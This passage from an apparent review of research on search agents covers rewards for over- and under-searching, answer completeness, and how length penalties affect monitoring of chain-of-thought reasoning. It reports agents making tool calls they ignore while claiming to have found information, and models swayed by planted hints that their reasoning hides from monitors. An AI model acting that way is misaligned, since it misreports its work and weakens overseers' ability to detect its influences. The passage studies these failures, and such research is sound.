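Wang, Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty alone did little for either the 3B or the 7B model. Nearly all of the 3B model's improvement came from the gain term. At 7B the two terms helped only when combined, a plausible result but one based on a single run of each version. The full 7B agent beat Search-R1 on three of the four datasets and scored 5 points lower on HotpotQA, which was part of Search-R1's training data.

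### Searches for what the model already knew

A search can also be redundant because the model could have answered from memory. In *Search Wisely*, Wu and colleagues measured how common this was and proposed β-GRPO, a training method that uses the model's own confidence. Confidence here is the lowest probability the model assigned to any token of its search queries. A correct run earns 1 if this probability is above 0.4 or if the model made no searches. All other runs earn 0.

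In five answers sampled per question from four Search-R1 models, the runs with more confident queries were more accurate in 10 of 16 comparisons and tied in the other 6. Training a 3B agent with β-GRPO raised average exact match from 30.9% to 34.4%. Over-search fell only slightly, from 21.1% to 19.9% of searches, while under-search fell from 42.0% to 34.7% of the steps without a search.

That is probably because the probability of a query's wording reflects how sure the model is of what to ask, not whether it needs to ask. In the printed example, the agent copied the question into the search box word for word, with a confidence of 0.99. As with other early penalties, a model trained from scratch with this reward did not learn to search effectively, so Wu and colleagues started from an agent that already could.

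*HiPRAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same group, has the agent write its reasoning as separate steps, each with a conclusion, and uses outside judges to check every step during training.

- For a step with a search, the model being trained answers the query from memory. If GPT-4.1 mini judges that answer equivalent to the step's conclusion, the search counts as redundant.
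- For a step without a search, GPT-5 mini checks the facts and the logic. A mistake counts as under-search.

A correct answer in the right format then earns

$$R = 1 + 0.4 \times \frac{\text{good steps}}{\text{all steps}}$$

and a wrong answer earns at most 0.2, for its format. Because the bonus depends on a share, padding can raise it. A run with one good step and one redundant search earns 1.2, and adding two easy, correct steps raises that to 1.3.

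HiPRAG measures accuracy by cover exact match, which accepts any answer that contains the reference answer. A 7B model trained with GRPO scored 61.2% without the bonus and 67.2% with it. An experiment with a 3B model trained with PPO tested the two checks separately.

| Steps that affect the bonus | Accuracy | Over-search | Under-search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no bonus) | 59.3% | 6.1% | 47.5% |
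| Searches only | 58.8% | 4.9% | 52.7% |
| Steps without a search only | 63.3% | 6.6% | 16.9% |
| Both | 64.1% | 4.9% | 38.1% |

Penalizing redundant searches alone slightly lowered accuracy and made the agent more likely to assert something false without looking it up. The full method gained 4.8 points, and the check on steps without a search gained 4.0 by itself. (The over-search rates in the second and fourth rows are identical on all seven test sets, which looks like a copying error, so the 4.9% in the second row is doubtful.) Even with an accurate detector of redundant searches, penalizing them was therefore safe only alongside a penalty for skipping searches the agent needed.

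### The disputed HiPRAG result

The abstract of *HiPRAG* reports that over-search fell from over 27% in earlier baselines to 2.3%, but the two figures come from different tests. The higher one is Search-R1's 27.7% from *Search Wisely*, which tested only multi-hop questions and let the agent draw on what it had already read. HiPRAG's test shows the model only the query. If an agent looks up a fact it has just read, the *Search Wisely* test counts the search as redundant, while HiPRAG's test does so only if the model also knew the fact from memory.

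On the newer test, the 7B agent trained without the bonus already had a rate of 5.2%, so the bonus lowered it by 2.9 points. The paper's introduction also reports an under-search rate as low as 29.0%, but for a different agent, trained with PPO, whose over-search rate was 6.2%.

Sun, Chong and colleagues reproduced HiPRAG for comparison with AutoSearch. Their version made fewer searches but was clearly less accurate. The two papers agree on the saving. In a comparison at 3B, Wu and colleagues counted 1.75 searches per question for HiPRAG and 2.45 for Search-R1. (They also claim 19% fewer searches than β-GRPO, but the per-set counts they print average out to a difference of about 10%.)

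The disagreement about accuracy is harder to resolve because the tests score answers differently. Wu and colleagues used cover exact match to train and test the agent, while the AutoSearch comparisons use strict exact match. The answer "She was born in McComb, Mississippi" is correct under cover exact match but wrong under strict exact match, and HiPRAG's training does not reward shorter wording. *HiPRAG* contains no strict exact match scores, so readers can't tell from its results how much of the gap comes from wording.

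A reproduction can also differ in its judge models, output format or choice of checkpoint. The judges seem unlikely to cause a large loss, since accuracy fell by only 0.7 points when Wu and colleagues replaced theirs with small open models of 4 billion parameters. Their checkpoint rule may matter more, since they used the last stable checkpoint whenever training collapsed. The loss could also be real. Their own agent searched less and was less accurate when only redundant searches affected the bonus, so a reproduction in which the other check worked poorly would produce the same pattern.

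### Steps the answer did not use

In long web searches, the model's prior knowledge matters less than which of its steps led to the answer. *CRISP* (Mo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to recognize those steps.

1. A large teacher model, Qwen3.5-397B, goes through a finished run backward from the answer. It marks a step as critical if the result contains evidence for the answer, or leads directly to it, and no later critical step supplies the same evidence better.
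2. A 9-billion-parameter model learns from these labels to mark all the critical steps in a single reading.
3. During GRPO training, a correct run with $K$ critical steps and $T$ other steps earns

$$R = 1 + 0.1 \times \frac{K}{K + 0.7\,T}$$

and a wrong run earns 0.

The labels are more complete when the teacher works backward through the run. The steps it labeled critical included every needed document in 80.3% of runs, compared with 72.9% when it read the whole run at once.

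Mo and colleagues trained agents from the same version of GLM-4.5-Air, a much larger model than those in most of these experiments. They tested the agents on BrowseComp, a set of hard web-research questions, and on the text questions of HLE-Verified, a corrected version of the expert-level exam Humanity's Last Exam.

| Reward | BrowseComp: accuracy, turns | HLE-Verified: accuracy, turns |
|---|---|---|
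| Correctness only | 36.2%, 30.95 | 33.0%, 9.86 |
| OTC (GRPO version) | 29.4%, 21.15 | 31.9%, 4.55 |
| CRISP | 35.7%, 26.28 | 33.4%, 6.58 |

CRISP cut turns by 15% and 33% with almost no change in accuracy. The BrowseComp test has about 260 questions, so half a point is one or two answers. OTC lost 6.8 points on BrowseComp, but it also removed twice as many turns there as CRISP did. A weaker OTC penalty might have lost less accuracy, so the comparison doesn't show whether the loss came from which steps OTC penalized or how strongly it penalized them.

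The change in behavior is better evidence that CRISP is selective. On BrowseComp, its agent made 5.5 fewer searches per question but opened 0.8 more pages, an increase of about 70%. In the World Bank run on GAIA, the 9B model failed to open a promising link. Runs also stayed shorter after Mo and colleagues removed the efficiency term and continued training on HLE-Verified. The agent took 6.4 turns per question, compared with 10.2 for the agent trained without the term from the start.

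Even after training, the recognizer marked 59% of the steps in correct BrowseComp runs as not critical. Many of these steps probably followed leads that looked reasonable but went nowhere. An agent can't know in advance which leads will fail, so the 59% figure overstates how many steps it could have skipped.

### Rewarding what a search adds

Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *IG-Search*, measure how much each search helps the model toward the right answer, much as SWAP does for stretches of reasoning. They compare the probability the model gives the reference answer after reading the real results with the probability after reading results taken from other questions:

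$$IG_t = \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{real results}) - \text{average of } \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{random results})$$

Training then divides $0.3 \times IG_t$ among the words in that query and adds each share to that word's advantage. Without the division, the model wrote very long queries to get a larger total bonus. The method ignores values between −0.5 and 0.5, multiplies the remaining negative ones by 0.1 and compresses very large ones.

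With a 3B model, this raised average exact match on the seven usual sets from 40.3% to 43.0%. The agent made 1.3 searches per question on single-hop sets and 2.4 on multi-hop sets, while AutoRefine, which Liang and colleagues built on, made 2.0 and 2.3. The new agent therefore saved searches mainly where one was usually enough, although the reward did not count searches.

The factor of 0.1 on negative values was essential. When unhelpful searches received the full penalty, the number of searches per question fell steadily toward 1.0 instead of settling near 1.85, and exact match dropped to 39.1%, lower than with no step-level signal. The penalty applied to the poorly worded queries of early training, so it discouraged searching much as a penalty on every call can.

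The signal also helps when every attempt at a question fails, which happened on 58% of questions at the start of training. A correctness reward gives GRPO no way to rank those attempts, but IG-Search can still favor one that found the right page and misread it over one that searched for "best picture movies".

In *KnowGPO* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a language model breaks each question into the single facts its answer depends on, and another model checks after every search which of those facts the results now support. A step earns one point per newly supported fact. GRPO then compares the step only with others that began with the same facts already supported, from any attempt at that question.

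Suppose three attempts have each established the same two facts out of four, and their next searches find one, zero and zero new facts. The step-level advantages are +1.41, −0.71 and −0.71. If none finds a new fact, all three get 0, so a failed search for a hard fact is penalized only if another attempt succeeded from the same position. Once an attempt has every fact, further searches also get 0, because no step from that position can find a new one. The checklist discourages unproductive searches while facts are missing, but it does not directly discourage searching after all of them are found. Any incentive to stop at that point has to come from the other part of the reward, which depends only on the final answer.

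Starting from Qwen3-8B, KnowGPO scored 38.8% on BrowseComp-ZH, a Chinese counterpart of BrowseComp, and 40.2% on the text questions of GAIA, while GRPO with only a correctness reward scored 32.9% and 35.0%. Chen and colleagues also tested a method that, like IG-Search, uses the model's own probability of the right answer, and it scored 32.2% and 37.9%. A checklist may therefore be a steadier signal than that probability on long, noisy web searches.

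### Steps that only look redundant

The detectors disagree about steps whose value is hard to see in hindsight.

| Method | Same query again | Search that confirms an answer on new pages | Search that only rules out a wrong candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| StepSearch | −1 | About 0 | About 0 |
| HiPRAG | Redundant only if the model knew the answer | Redundant only if the model knew the answer | Redundant only if the model knew the answer |
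| CRISP | One of the two is redundant | Usually one of the two is redundant | Always redundant |
| IG-Search | About 0 | Positive if it makes the right answer clearly more probable | Positive if it makes the right answer clearly more probable |
| KnowGPO | No gain | No gain | No gain |

CRISP's instructions to the teacher exclude steps that only eliminate a wrong option. Suppose one agent checks three candidates, rejects them and then finds the right one in two steps, while another tries the right one first. Both answer correctly, but the efficiency factor is 0.49 for the first and 1 for the second. Over many questions, this difference favors committing to the first plausible candidate, which is risky for agents that already tend to look for supporting evidence rather than contradictions.

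Mo and colleagues offer a partial reply. They removed the final answers from 100 runs on HLE-Verified and had the agent continue from all or part of each run. It answered 35% correctly from the full run, 33% from the critical steps alone and 27% from the other steps alone. So the critical steps contain most of what the agent needs to state the answer. But the experiment can't show that the agent would have found those steps without first ruling something out, and the gap between 33% and 27% is only six questions.

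Searches that confirm an answer raise a similar problem. Wang, Zheng and colleagues penalize repeated confirming searches because they found that these waste the budget and amplify hallucinations, though they give no figures. HiPRAG's test has a subtler fault. It labels a search redundant when the model's guess turns out to match the search result, but the agent couldn't know that before searching.

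The size of this effect follows from the reward. Suppose a question needs one step, the model is right from memory with probability $p$, and a search always finds the answer. Searching earns 1.4 when the guess would have been wrong and 1 when it would have been right, or $1.4 - 0.4p$ on average. Answering from memory earns 1.4 when right and 0.2 when wrong, or $0.2 + 1.2p$ on average. The two are equal at $p = 0.75$, so a model with $p = 0.8$ earns more by guessing, although searching would prevent an error on one question in five.

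IG-Search handles confirming searches better. In one example, the question was who fathered the father of modern experimental psychology. The first search returned a page naming Maximilian Wundt, and the second, on Wilhelm Wundt's father, still had a gain of 0.74 because it made the model more confident. In another example, the model already knew that the Eiffel Tower was completed in 1889. A sensible search returned a page that also mentioned 1887, the year construction began, which lowered the probability of "1889" from about 0.84 to 0.66. The method ignores losses as small as this gain of −0.24, so it did not penalize the query. Without this filter, average exact match was 1.4 points lower.

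Judges also make mistakes. Wu and colleagues checked 200 HiPRAG runs by hand and found the verdicts 98.3% accurate on over-search and 95.6% accurate on under-search. The first figure may overstate how well judges detect redundant searches, because these were rare. If 5% of searches are redundant, a judge that never flagged any would be 95% accurate, and an error rate of 1.7% could mean that about a third of the flags are wrong. Wu and colleagues argue that a false flag does little harm, since it does not change the information the agent has found. Their test with weaker judges supports this for over-search, which stayed at 4.9%. Under-search rose from 38.1% to 42.4%, so errors matter more when a judge misses that the agent should have searched.

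## Completeness: how an agent can tell that it has found enough

Methods that separate useful steps from redundant ones work backward from an answer, which in most of the experiments is a single phrase. Many real requests need an answer with several parts. If a user asks which countries had made a soft landing on the Moon by the end of 2024, the full answer is the Soviet Union, the United States, China, India and Japan. An agent that names only the first three says nothing false but leaves out India and Japan.

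The usual metrics give this answer very different scores. Exact match gives it 0, the same as a wrong answer. F1 gives it 0.83, because it contains five of the seven words in the reference. A judge model that only checks whether each statement is true would give it full marks.

The agent also gets little warning that something is missing. India landed on the Moon in August 2023 and Japan in January 2024, so older pages list only three countries. An agent that keeps finding the same three could easily conclude that the list is complete. Missing information is usually more obvious in a two-hop question, since an agent can't look up a singer's birthplace before it knows who the singer is.

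### Why a penalty tuned on short answers may not suit long ones

A one-phrase answer earns its whole reward at once, so the two or three searches that find it share a reward of 1. When the answer is a list or a report, each search may add only a small part of it. Suppose the reward is the fraction of the list found, and each search finds one item. The table shows how much of the list an agent should find to maximize its reward under the two mild penalties that did no harm on the invented one-phrase questions.

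| Items in the full answer | Additive penalty, 0.05 per search | Gated factor, $1 - 0.05n$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | All | All |
| 20 | Any share earns the same reward, 0 | Half |
| 40 | None | A quarter |

With the additive penalty, a search raises the reward only if the list has fewer than 20 items. With the gated factor, the expected reward for $n$ searches on a list of $K$ items is $\frac{n}{K}(1 - 0.05n)$, which is highest at 10 searches however long the list is. An agent trained with the gated factor would stop after 10 searches on a 40-item list and might still write a fluent, accurate report.

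A budget that grows with the task would avoid this. CARE-PO also gives credit for evidence found, but its training tasks had budgets of only three to five calls. No published study seems to have measured how a search budget or a step penalty affects the completeness of long reports. The evidence on stopping comes mostly from short-answer questions.

### Checking each part of the question

Multi-hop questions can partly substitute for long reports because their makers recorded which facts each answer depends on. *HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) uses these facts to decide when an agent should stop.

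1. Before the search starts, the method lists one claim for each hop. For the question about the fragrance Curious, one claim would concern the singer behind it and another her birthplace.
2. After each search, a 3-billion-parameter checking model compares the new sentences with each claim and labels them a match, a partial match or no match.
3. The program ends the search once every claim has a match.

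The agent doesn't change. The claims come either from the dataset's list of supporting facts, which a real system wouldn't have, or from a small model that sees only the question.

Roh and Han tested this on agents that they prompted to break a question into sub-questions and search for each one. The agents searched a small pool of sentences that always contained the evidence. A separate model then answered from what the agent retrieved, so the accuracy figures reflect the retrieved evidence more than the agent's writing. The table gives accuracy and the average number of searches for a 3B agent.

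| Test set | No check | Claims from the dataset | Claims from the question | Always three searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 30.6%, 5.71 | 29.7%, 3.15 | 30.5%, 4.69 | 29.4%, 3.00 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 18.4%, 5.52 | 19.9%, 3.46 | 18.5%, 4.56 | 18.4%, 3.00 |
| MuSiQue | 8.3%, 5.56 | 8.6%, 4.47 | 7.5%, 5.40 | 6.6%, 3.00 |

(For MuSiQue, the first two columns leave out 115 questions that had no usable claims. On the full set, the agent without the check scored 7.6% with 5.52 searches.)

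With the dataset's claims, the check cut searches by 20% to 45% and changed accuracy by at most 1.5 points. With claims written from the question alone, which is the realistic version, it cut searches by 18%, 17% and 2%. A fixed limit of three searches cut them by more than that and lowered accuracy by about a point on both HotpotQA and MuSiQue, so for this agent the realistic check is only slightly better than a fixed limit.

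The savings also depend partly on the agent rarely stopping by itself. Roh and Han say it used up its search budget on 78% to 88% of questions, although its average of about 5.6 searches is too low for that if the limit was eight, as they state. The checking model processed several thousand more tokens per question than the agent saved, but in a timed test on 100 HotpotQA questions, total time still fell by 35% with the dataset's claims and 14% with generated ones.

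The 7B agent, by contrast, stopped by itself on nearly every question, often before the retrieved sentences supported every claim. When it stopped too early, Roh and Han made it continue until every claim had a match or it reached eight searches.

| Test set | Stopped without full support | Found full support when extended | Accuracy gain, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 51% | 57% | +8.2 points |
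| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 64% | 49% | +2.7 points |
| MuSiQue | 79% | 19% | +4.3 points |

On the flagged HotpotQA questions, accuracy rose from 16.2% to 32.3%. This agent had no penalty for searching, so its under-searching came from the model and its prompt. A penalty on every search would probably have made the under-searching worse.

The gains came mostly from questions where the extra searches found the missing evidence. On HotpotQA, those questions gained 26.2 points and the others 2.7. The check was more useful for choosing which questions to search further than for deciding when to stop. With claims written from the question, only 2% of the extended MuSiQue runs satisfied the check, so nearly all continued to the limit, yet accuracy over the whole set still rose by 3.6 points. On the flagged HotpotQA questions, always continuing to the limit scored 31.1%, only 1.2 points lower than stopping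 once the claims had support.

The check rarely ended a search when the agent searched all of Wikipedia. On HotpotQA, it ended the search on 6.4% of questions, compared with 67.6% in the small pool, and reduced the number of searches by 4%. Accuracy was 39.1% on the questions where it ended the search and 10.9% overall, so fully supported answers were more likely to be right. The test used the dataset's claims, so a deployed system might do worse.

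The method fixes its list of claims before the search begins, so it suits questions whose parts are clear from the wording. For the Moon question, the checking model would need to know there are five countries to find, which is most of the answer. Roh and Han suggest rewriting the claims as evidence comes in. That would help with parts the agent has read about, but probably less with parts that none of its results mention.

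### Judging the evidence without acting on it

An agent might not need an outside check if it could judge its own evidence and stop accordingly. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* with a search tool that they could make fail by returning a paragraph from a different question. Agents had eight actions to answer a HotpotQA question. After each result, the researchers asked the model whether the result was useful, using a copy of the conversation so that asking could not influence the run.

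Every model asked to judge the failed results labeled them useless 97% to 100% of the time, but most kept searching anyway. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered only one on its own. When the program forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right.

Zhang and colleagues then tried more detailed prompts. One stated the limit of eight actions, showed a counter and said that an unanswered question counted as wrong. Another told the agents to answer after five useless results in a row. The researchers also tested enforcing this rule by removing the option to search. The table shows the share of questions each agent answered correctly, averaged over six patterns of tool behavior, including some in which the tool recovered and one in which it never failed.

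| Agent | No instruction | Limit stated | Rule stated | Rule enforced | Limit stated and rule enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.2% | 32.8% | 20.6% | 23.7% | 37.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.3% | 31.2% | 26.7% | 32.8% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.8% | 46.4% | 43.9% | 47.4% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.9% | 58.1% | 52.6% | 57.2% | 57.8% |

Stating the limit worked about as well as enforcing the rule, and much better for Qwen2.5-7B. But when the tool never recovered, the smaller models gave 51% to 79% of their answers on the last allowed action. Doubling the limit from eight actions to sixteen moved the answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth, and the agents made about twice as many calls without becoming more accurate. With the enforced rule, they answered at the same point under both limits.

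A stated budget can improve accuracy without teaching an agent to recognize when it has enough evidence. Stating a penalty of 0.05 per call in the prompt did no better for the smaller models. Training a model to search didn't solve the problem either. With a broken tool, Search-R1 used its whole search budget on 45% of questions and answered from memory after one or two searches on another 27%.

These experiments concern when to give up on a source, which is only part of completeness. When the tool never works, a correct answer has to come from memory, which counts as a success here but would be an unsourced claim in a report. The threshold of five also suits tools that recover after at most three failures, as these did. With later recoveries, the rule sometimes made the agent give up just before the tool started working again.

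### Prompts that discourage calls, and signals inside the model

Telling an agent to use fewer tools is the simplest way to save calls, but *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* found that this reduces accuracy most on hard tasks. It compared a neutral prompt with one that described the tools as expensive and asked the model to use them sparingly. The test covered 18 kinds of task, such as arithmetic, factual questions and tracing what a program does, each at three levels of difficulty. Models can do most of the easy tasks without tools and almost none of the hard ones. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, each one-call reduction in the average number of calls per task lowered accuracy by 17 points on easy tasks and 42 points on hard ones. Llama-3.3-70B lost almost no accuracy on either, so the effect depends on the model.

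Asking the model to reason about whether it needed a tool before acting helped on easy tasks, lowering Qwen3-14B's loss from 14.9 points per saved call to 6.6. On hard tasks the loss was still 34.7 points. With Llama-3.1-8B, this reasoning cut accuracy from 79.5% to 31.2%, because the model described calling a tool without producing a valid call.

The models' internal activity was a better guide than their written reasoning to whether they would fail without a tool. A simple classifier was trained on each model's activity just before it started to write. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the classifier ranked the pair correctly 89% to 96% of the time. Basing the opening sentence of the model's reply on the classifier's prediction cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%.

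Qi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *MetaRAG*, use a similar signal during training. Before each action, they ask the model in a separate pass whether it can answer confidently, and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no". A step counts as consistent if the model searches when "no" is more likely or answers when "yes" is more likely. A correct run gets a reward of 1 plus a bonus of up to 0.1 for its share of consistent steps, and a wrong run gets 0. The table gives averages over the seven usual test sets for a 3B model.

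| Version | Exact match | Searches |
|---|---|---|
| No consistency bonus | 41.9% | 2.14 |
| Bonus counts only needless searches as faults | 41.3% | 1.33 |
| Bonus counts only premature answers as faults | 42.4% | 2.56 |
| Both faults | 41.7% | 1.60 |
| Both faults, with the bonus also paid on wrong answers | 39.6% | 1.12 |

The bonus cut searches by a quarter with almost no change in accuracy. Giving it for wrong answers as well led to the fewest searches and the lowest accuracy, another case where a reward for economy works only if it depends on a correct answer. However, this signal and the classifier both concern whether the model can answer, and a model could be confident about the Moon question after finding only three countries.

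### Rewards that encourage more searching

Some developers have the opposite aim and want agents to search for longer. Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LEXIHORIZON*, train a 9-billion-parameter agent to search the web in cases where a slightly different wording can decide whether the right page turns up. A judge model gives each answer a score $y$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and the main part of the reward for a run with $N$ tool calls is

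$$0.9\,y\,\big(1 + \min(0.005N,\ 0.15)\big)$$

A fully correct answer thus earns 0.9 with no calls and about 1.04 with 30 or more, before an overall cap on the reward. A wrong answer earns nothing from this part of the reward, however much the agent searched. This is the reverse of a gated penalty, so when all 16 attempts at a question are fully correct, training favors the ones with more calls.

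The trained agent beat its untrained base model on all three test sets, scoring 59.8% against 51.1% on XBench, 35.9% against 32.0% on WebWalkerQA and 38.5% against 36.4% on BrowseComp-ZH. It made 54.9 calls per question, well past the point where the bonus stops growing. But Nong and colleagues did not train a version without the bonus, so its effect is unknown. Another version, trained with the same bonus, kept every search result in its context, while the main agent kept only the five most recent in full. That version made only 29.5 calls per question, so managing the context probably mattered more than the bonus.

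Dropping old results can also make an answer incomplete, because an agent may find a fact and lose it before writing the answer. Nong and colleagues examined 55 runs in which a dropped result had contained evidence for the answer. In all 23 runs with up to 40 calls, the agent had already copied the evidence into its reasoning. It had done so in only 21 of the 32 longer runs.

*SciLENS* (Zheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to rewarding complete answers. Its 30-billion-parameter agent uses a local database of about 12 million papers to answer scientific questions and summarize literature, sometimes with charts. During reinforcement learning, a judge model scores each run against a checklist written for that question. The checklist's weighted items cover planning, evidence and the answer. The main reward equation has no penalty per tool call.

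One of their test checklists shows how this differs from exact match. The question asks only for an odds ratio from a study of a parasitic disease. Reporting the correct value, 2.5, earns 40% of the score for accuracy. Another 35% is for giving the confidence interval, 1.3 to 5.0, which a careful reader would want.

Over 1,200 training steps, the number of calls per question started at about 48, dipped briefly, rose to nearly 58 and settled at about 53. Zheng and colleagues interpret the dip as the agent dropping redundant calls and the rise as a response to the demand for evidence. The dip could also come from the reward for correct formatting, since each extra call is another chance for a formatting error. Zheng and colleagues did not test either explanation.

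The agent used at least some of its calls to check what it had found. In the printed run for the odds-ratio question, it found the right figure in a 2007 paper and then looked through later papers that cited it to see whether the figure still held. A flat penalty or CRISP would discourage such confirming searches. In another run, the agent failed to find the passage it needed, gave up and answered wrongly from memory, so even a reward with no penalty on calls did not prevent it from searching too little.

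All the models in the comparison had the same limit of 200 calls, so the results don't show how much of a checklist an agent would complete with 20 or 50.

### Calls that don't affect the answer

Rewarding more searches assumes that the agent uses what it finds. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that make correctly formatted calls but reason without depending on the results, which it calls tool-call hacking. The bonus in LexiHorizon could encourage this, because an agent that answers correctly from memory gets a higher reward if it adds 30 pointless searches. A separate penalty for repeated content would catch only the crudest cases.

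There is little evidence that such calls are common. Ma and colleagues retrained an agent, DeepResearcher, with more tools and found that 94.6% of its calls went to web search and only 3.2% to opening pages. This may mean that the agent ignores what it reads, but it could also mean that search snippets are often enough for short-answer questions. In a more direct test, they replaced a tool's result with the word "content", and the agent's next thought stated that it had found the information. They say they saw this consistently, but they give only one example and no rate.

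Their remedy makes the agent declare after each result whether it was helpful and cite the passages it relied on. During training, they sometimes swap the cited passages for unrelated text and measure how far the model's probability of declaring the result helpful falls. The agent's reward for that step is the size of the fall, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.2 gives a reward of 0.7. With the same tools, the resulting 7B agent scored an F1 of 68.3 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 54.9 on HotpotQA, compared with 61.2 and 50.3 for the retrained DeepResearcher.

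The swap tests whether the agent's judgment of a passage depends on the passage. Another part of the reward scores whether the cited passages support the final answer. Neither part checks for facts the agent never looked up, so an answer to the Moon question with three countries and three good citations could earn full marks on both.

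## What shortened reasoning leaves out for those who monitor it

Ma and colleagues had to swap an agent's sources to find out whether it relied on them. Reading its reasoning is a simpler check. Developers do this, often with a second model as the monitor, to catch errors and misconduct that the answer alone doesn't reveal, such as cheating on a test or telling users what they want to hear. In the 13 evaluations in OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitors that read the reasoning did much better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only actions and answers.

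A length penalty could make a model's reasoning less useful for monitoring while accuracy stays the same, because the reward depends only on the answer and the number of tokens. Suppose a model picks an option because the user mentioned that colleagues favor it. A sentence admitting this would add tokens without improving the answer, so the penalty would discourage it. But much of what a penalty removes is no use to a monitor either. For example, when Arora and Zanette asked their original model "How much is 1+1?", it produced more than a page of reasoning.

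Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish legibility, whether a person can follow the reasoning, from coverage, whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. Shorter reasoning can stay legible and lose coverage. It can also keep its coverage but mislead, if it gives a sound argument for an answer that the model chose for another reason. Researchers test for this by planting a hint and checking whether the monitor notices its influence.

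### Planted hints and shorter reasoning

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics, with three kinds of length pressure:

- ThinkPrune cuts every attempt off at a fixed number of tokens and scores what is there.
- L1 puts a target length in the prompt and lowers the reward for missing it in either direction.
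- The Kimi k1.5 reward favors correct attempts that are shorter than the others at the same problem.

They then ran two tests with a monitor that saw only the reasoning. In the first, they added a sentence naming a wrong option to each of 150 medical exam questions, for example by claiming that most colleagues believed it was correct. In the second, the model advised a user on a decision after seeing information about the user's views, such as a short profile or some Slack messages.

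The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines how often the monitor detects the influence with how rarely it raises a false alarm. Suppose a hint raises the share of answers that match it from 20% to 50%. At least 60% of the matching answers are then due to the hint. If the monitor flags 45% of the matching answers, its detection score is 0.45/0.60, or 0.75. If it also correctly leaves 90% of the other answers unflagged, its overall score is 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.68.

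On the advice questions, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version, although some wrote 70% less. Even the shortest reasoning began by summarizing the user's profile and related the answer to it; mentioning such an influence takes only a sentence.

On the medical questions, most trained models lost 0.1 or less, but L1 with a target of 512 tokens lost more than 0.2 with all three models. Qwen3-4B, for example, fell from 0.87 to 0.62. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that, among Qwen3-8B's answers that matched the planted claim, the monitor judged that the model had ignored the claim in 40% of cases, up from 6% before training. With Qwen3-4B, the reasoning mentioned the claim only as agreeing with a clinical argument in 37% of these answers, up from 11%.

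The L1 results come closest to isolating the effect of length, because each model was trained once and then tested with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens. Qwen3-4B lost little monitorability with the longest target and more with each shorter one. Since the weights were the same, the shorter target caused the difference. The comparison with the original models isolates length less well, because no run used the same training without length pressure, and reinforcement learning can change monitorability by itself.

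Lewis-Lim and colleagues conclude that the drop in score depends on how far the reasoning shrinks relative to the model's usual length, not on how many tokens remain. Across their settings, the drop correlated with relative shortening at 0.68. They also note that Olmo3-7B with the 512-token target wrote more than Qwen3-8B trained with ThinkPrune, yet scored 0.49 against 0.83. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it consists of a correlation and a comparison of two different models.

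The planted claims also swayed some of the models more after training. The claim about colleagues raised Qwen3-4B's chance of giving the wrong option by 21 percentage points before training and by 31 points after L1 training with the shortest target. For this model, the influence became stronger and harder to detect, and an accuracy score on ordinary questions would not reveal either change. The user's views did not sway the trained models more than before.

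Lewis-Lim and colleagues describe two earlier experiments, each with a single kind of penalty. MacDermott and others found that a penalty on word count had no consistent effect on monitorability. Kaufmann and others predicted that length penalties would reduce monitorability, and confirmed this in toy tasks by penalizing reasoning above a set length.

### Predicting what the model will do next

Someone may also read the reasoning to learn what drives a model's decisions in general. Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured this with seven tasks, mostly predictions about a person, such as whether a patient has diabetes. Other language models saw one case with the trained model's answer and had to guess its answer to a similar case, first without its reasoning and then with it. If $a_{\text{no}}$ and $a_{\text{cot}}$ are the shares they guessed correctly, the score is

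$$\frac{a_{\text{cot}} - a_{\text{no}}}{1 - a_{\text{no}}}$$

which is the share of the possible improvement that the reasoning delivered. For the original Qwen3-4B, the guesses improved from 66.6% to 77.5%, for a score of 32.7%.

| Model | Original | ThinkPrune | Kimi's reward | L1, 512 tokens | L1, 1,000 tokens | L1, 3,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.8% | 29.6% | 33.1% | 30.6% | 26.4% | 25.3% |
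| Qwen3-4B | 32.7% | 29.0% | 23.0% | 24.6% | 24.3% | 26.4% |
| Olmo3-7B | 38.4% | 38.5% | 29.7% | 21.5% | 21.3% | 20.3% |

The score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 trained settings. Giving a trained model six times as many tokens did not recover the lost score, and it made the score slightly worse for two of the models (L1 columns). The loss therefore seems to come from how training changed the model rather than from the brevity of any one explanation.

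Lewis-Lim and colleagues estimate that less consistent answers explain more than half of the loss in score in 8 of the 11 settings. In the diabetes task, Olmo3-7B initially predicted diabetes for every patient with glucose in the diabetic range and for only 1% of the others, and it cited glucose as the deciding factor in its reasoning. After L1 training with the 1,000-token target, it predicted diabetes in 91% of samples for the first group, about half for prediabetic patients and a quarter for those with normal glucose. It still cited glucose as the main risk factor, but its answers no longer followed glucose reliably, and its score on this task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

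### Longer reasoning can help or hurt

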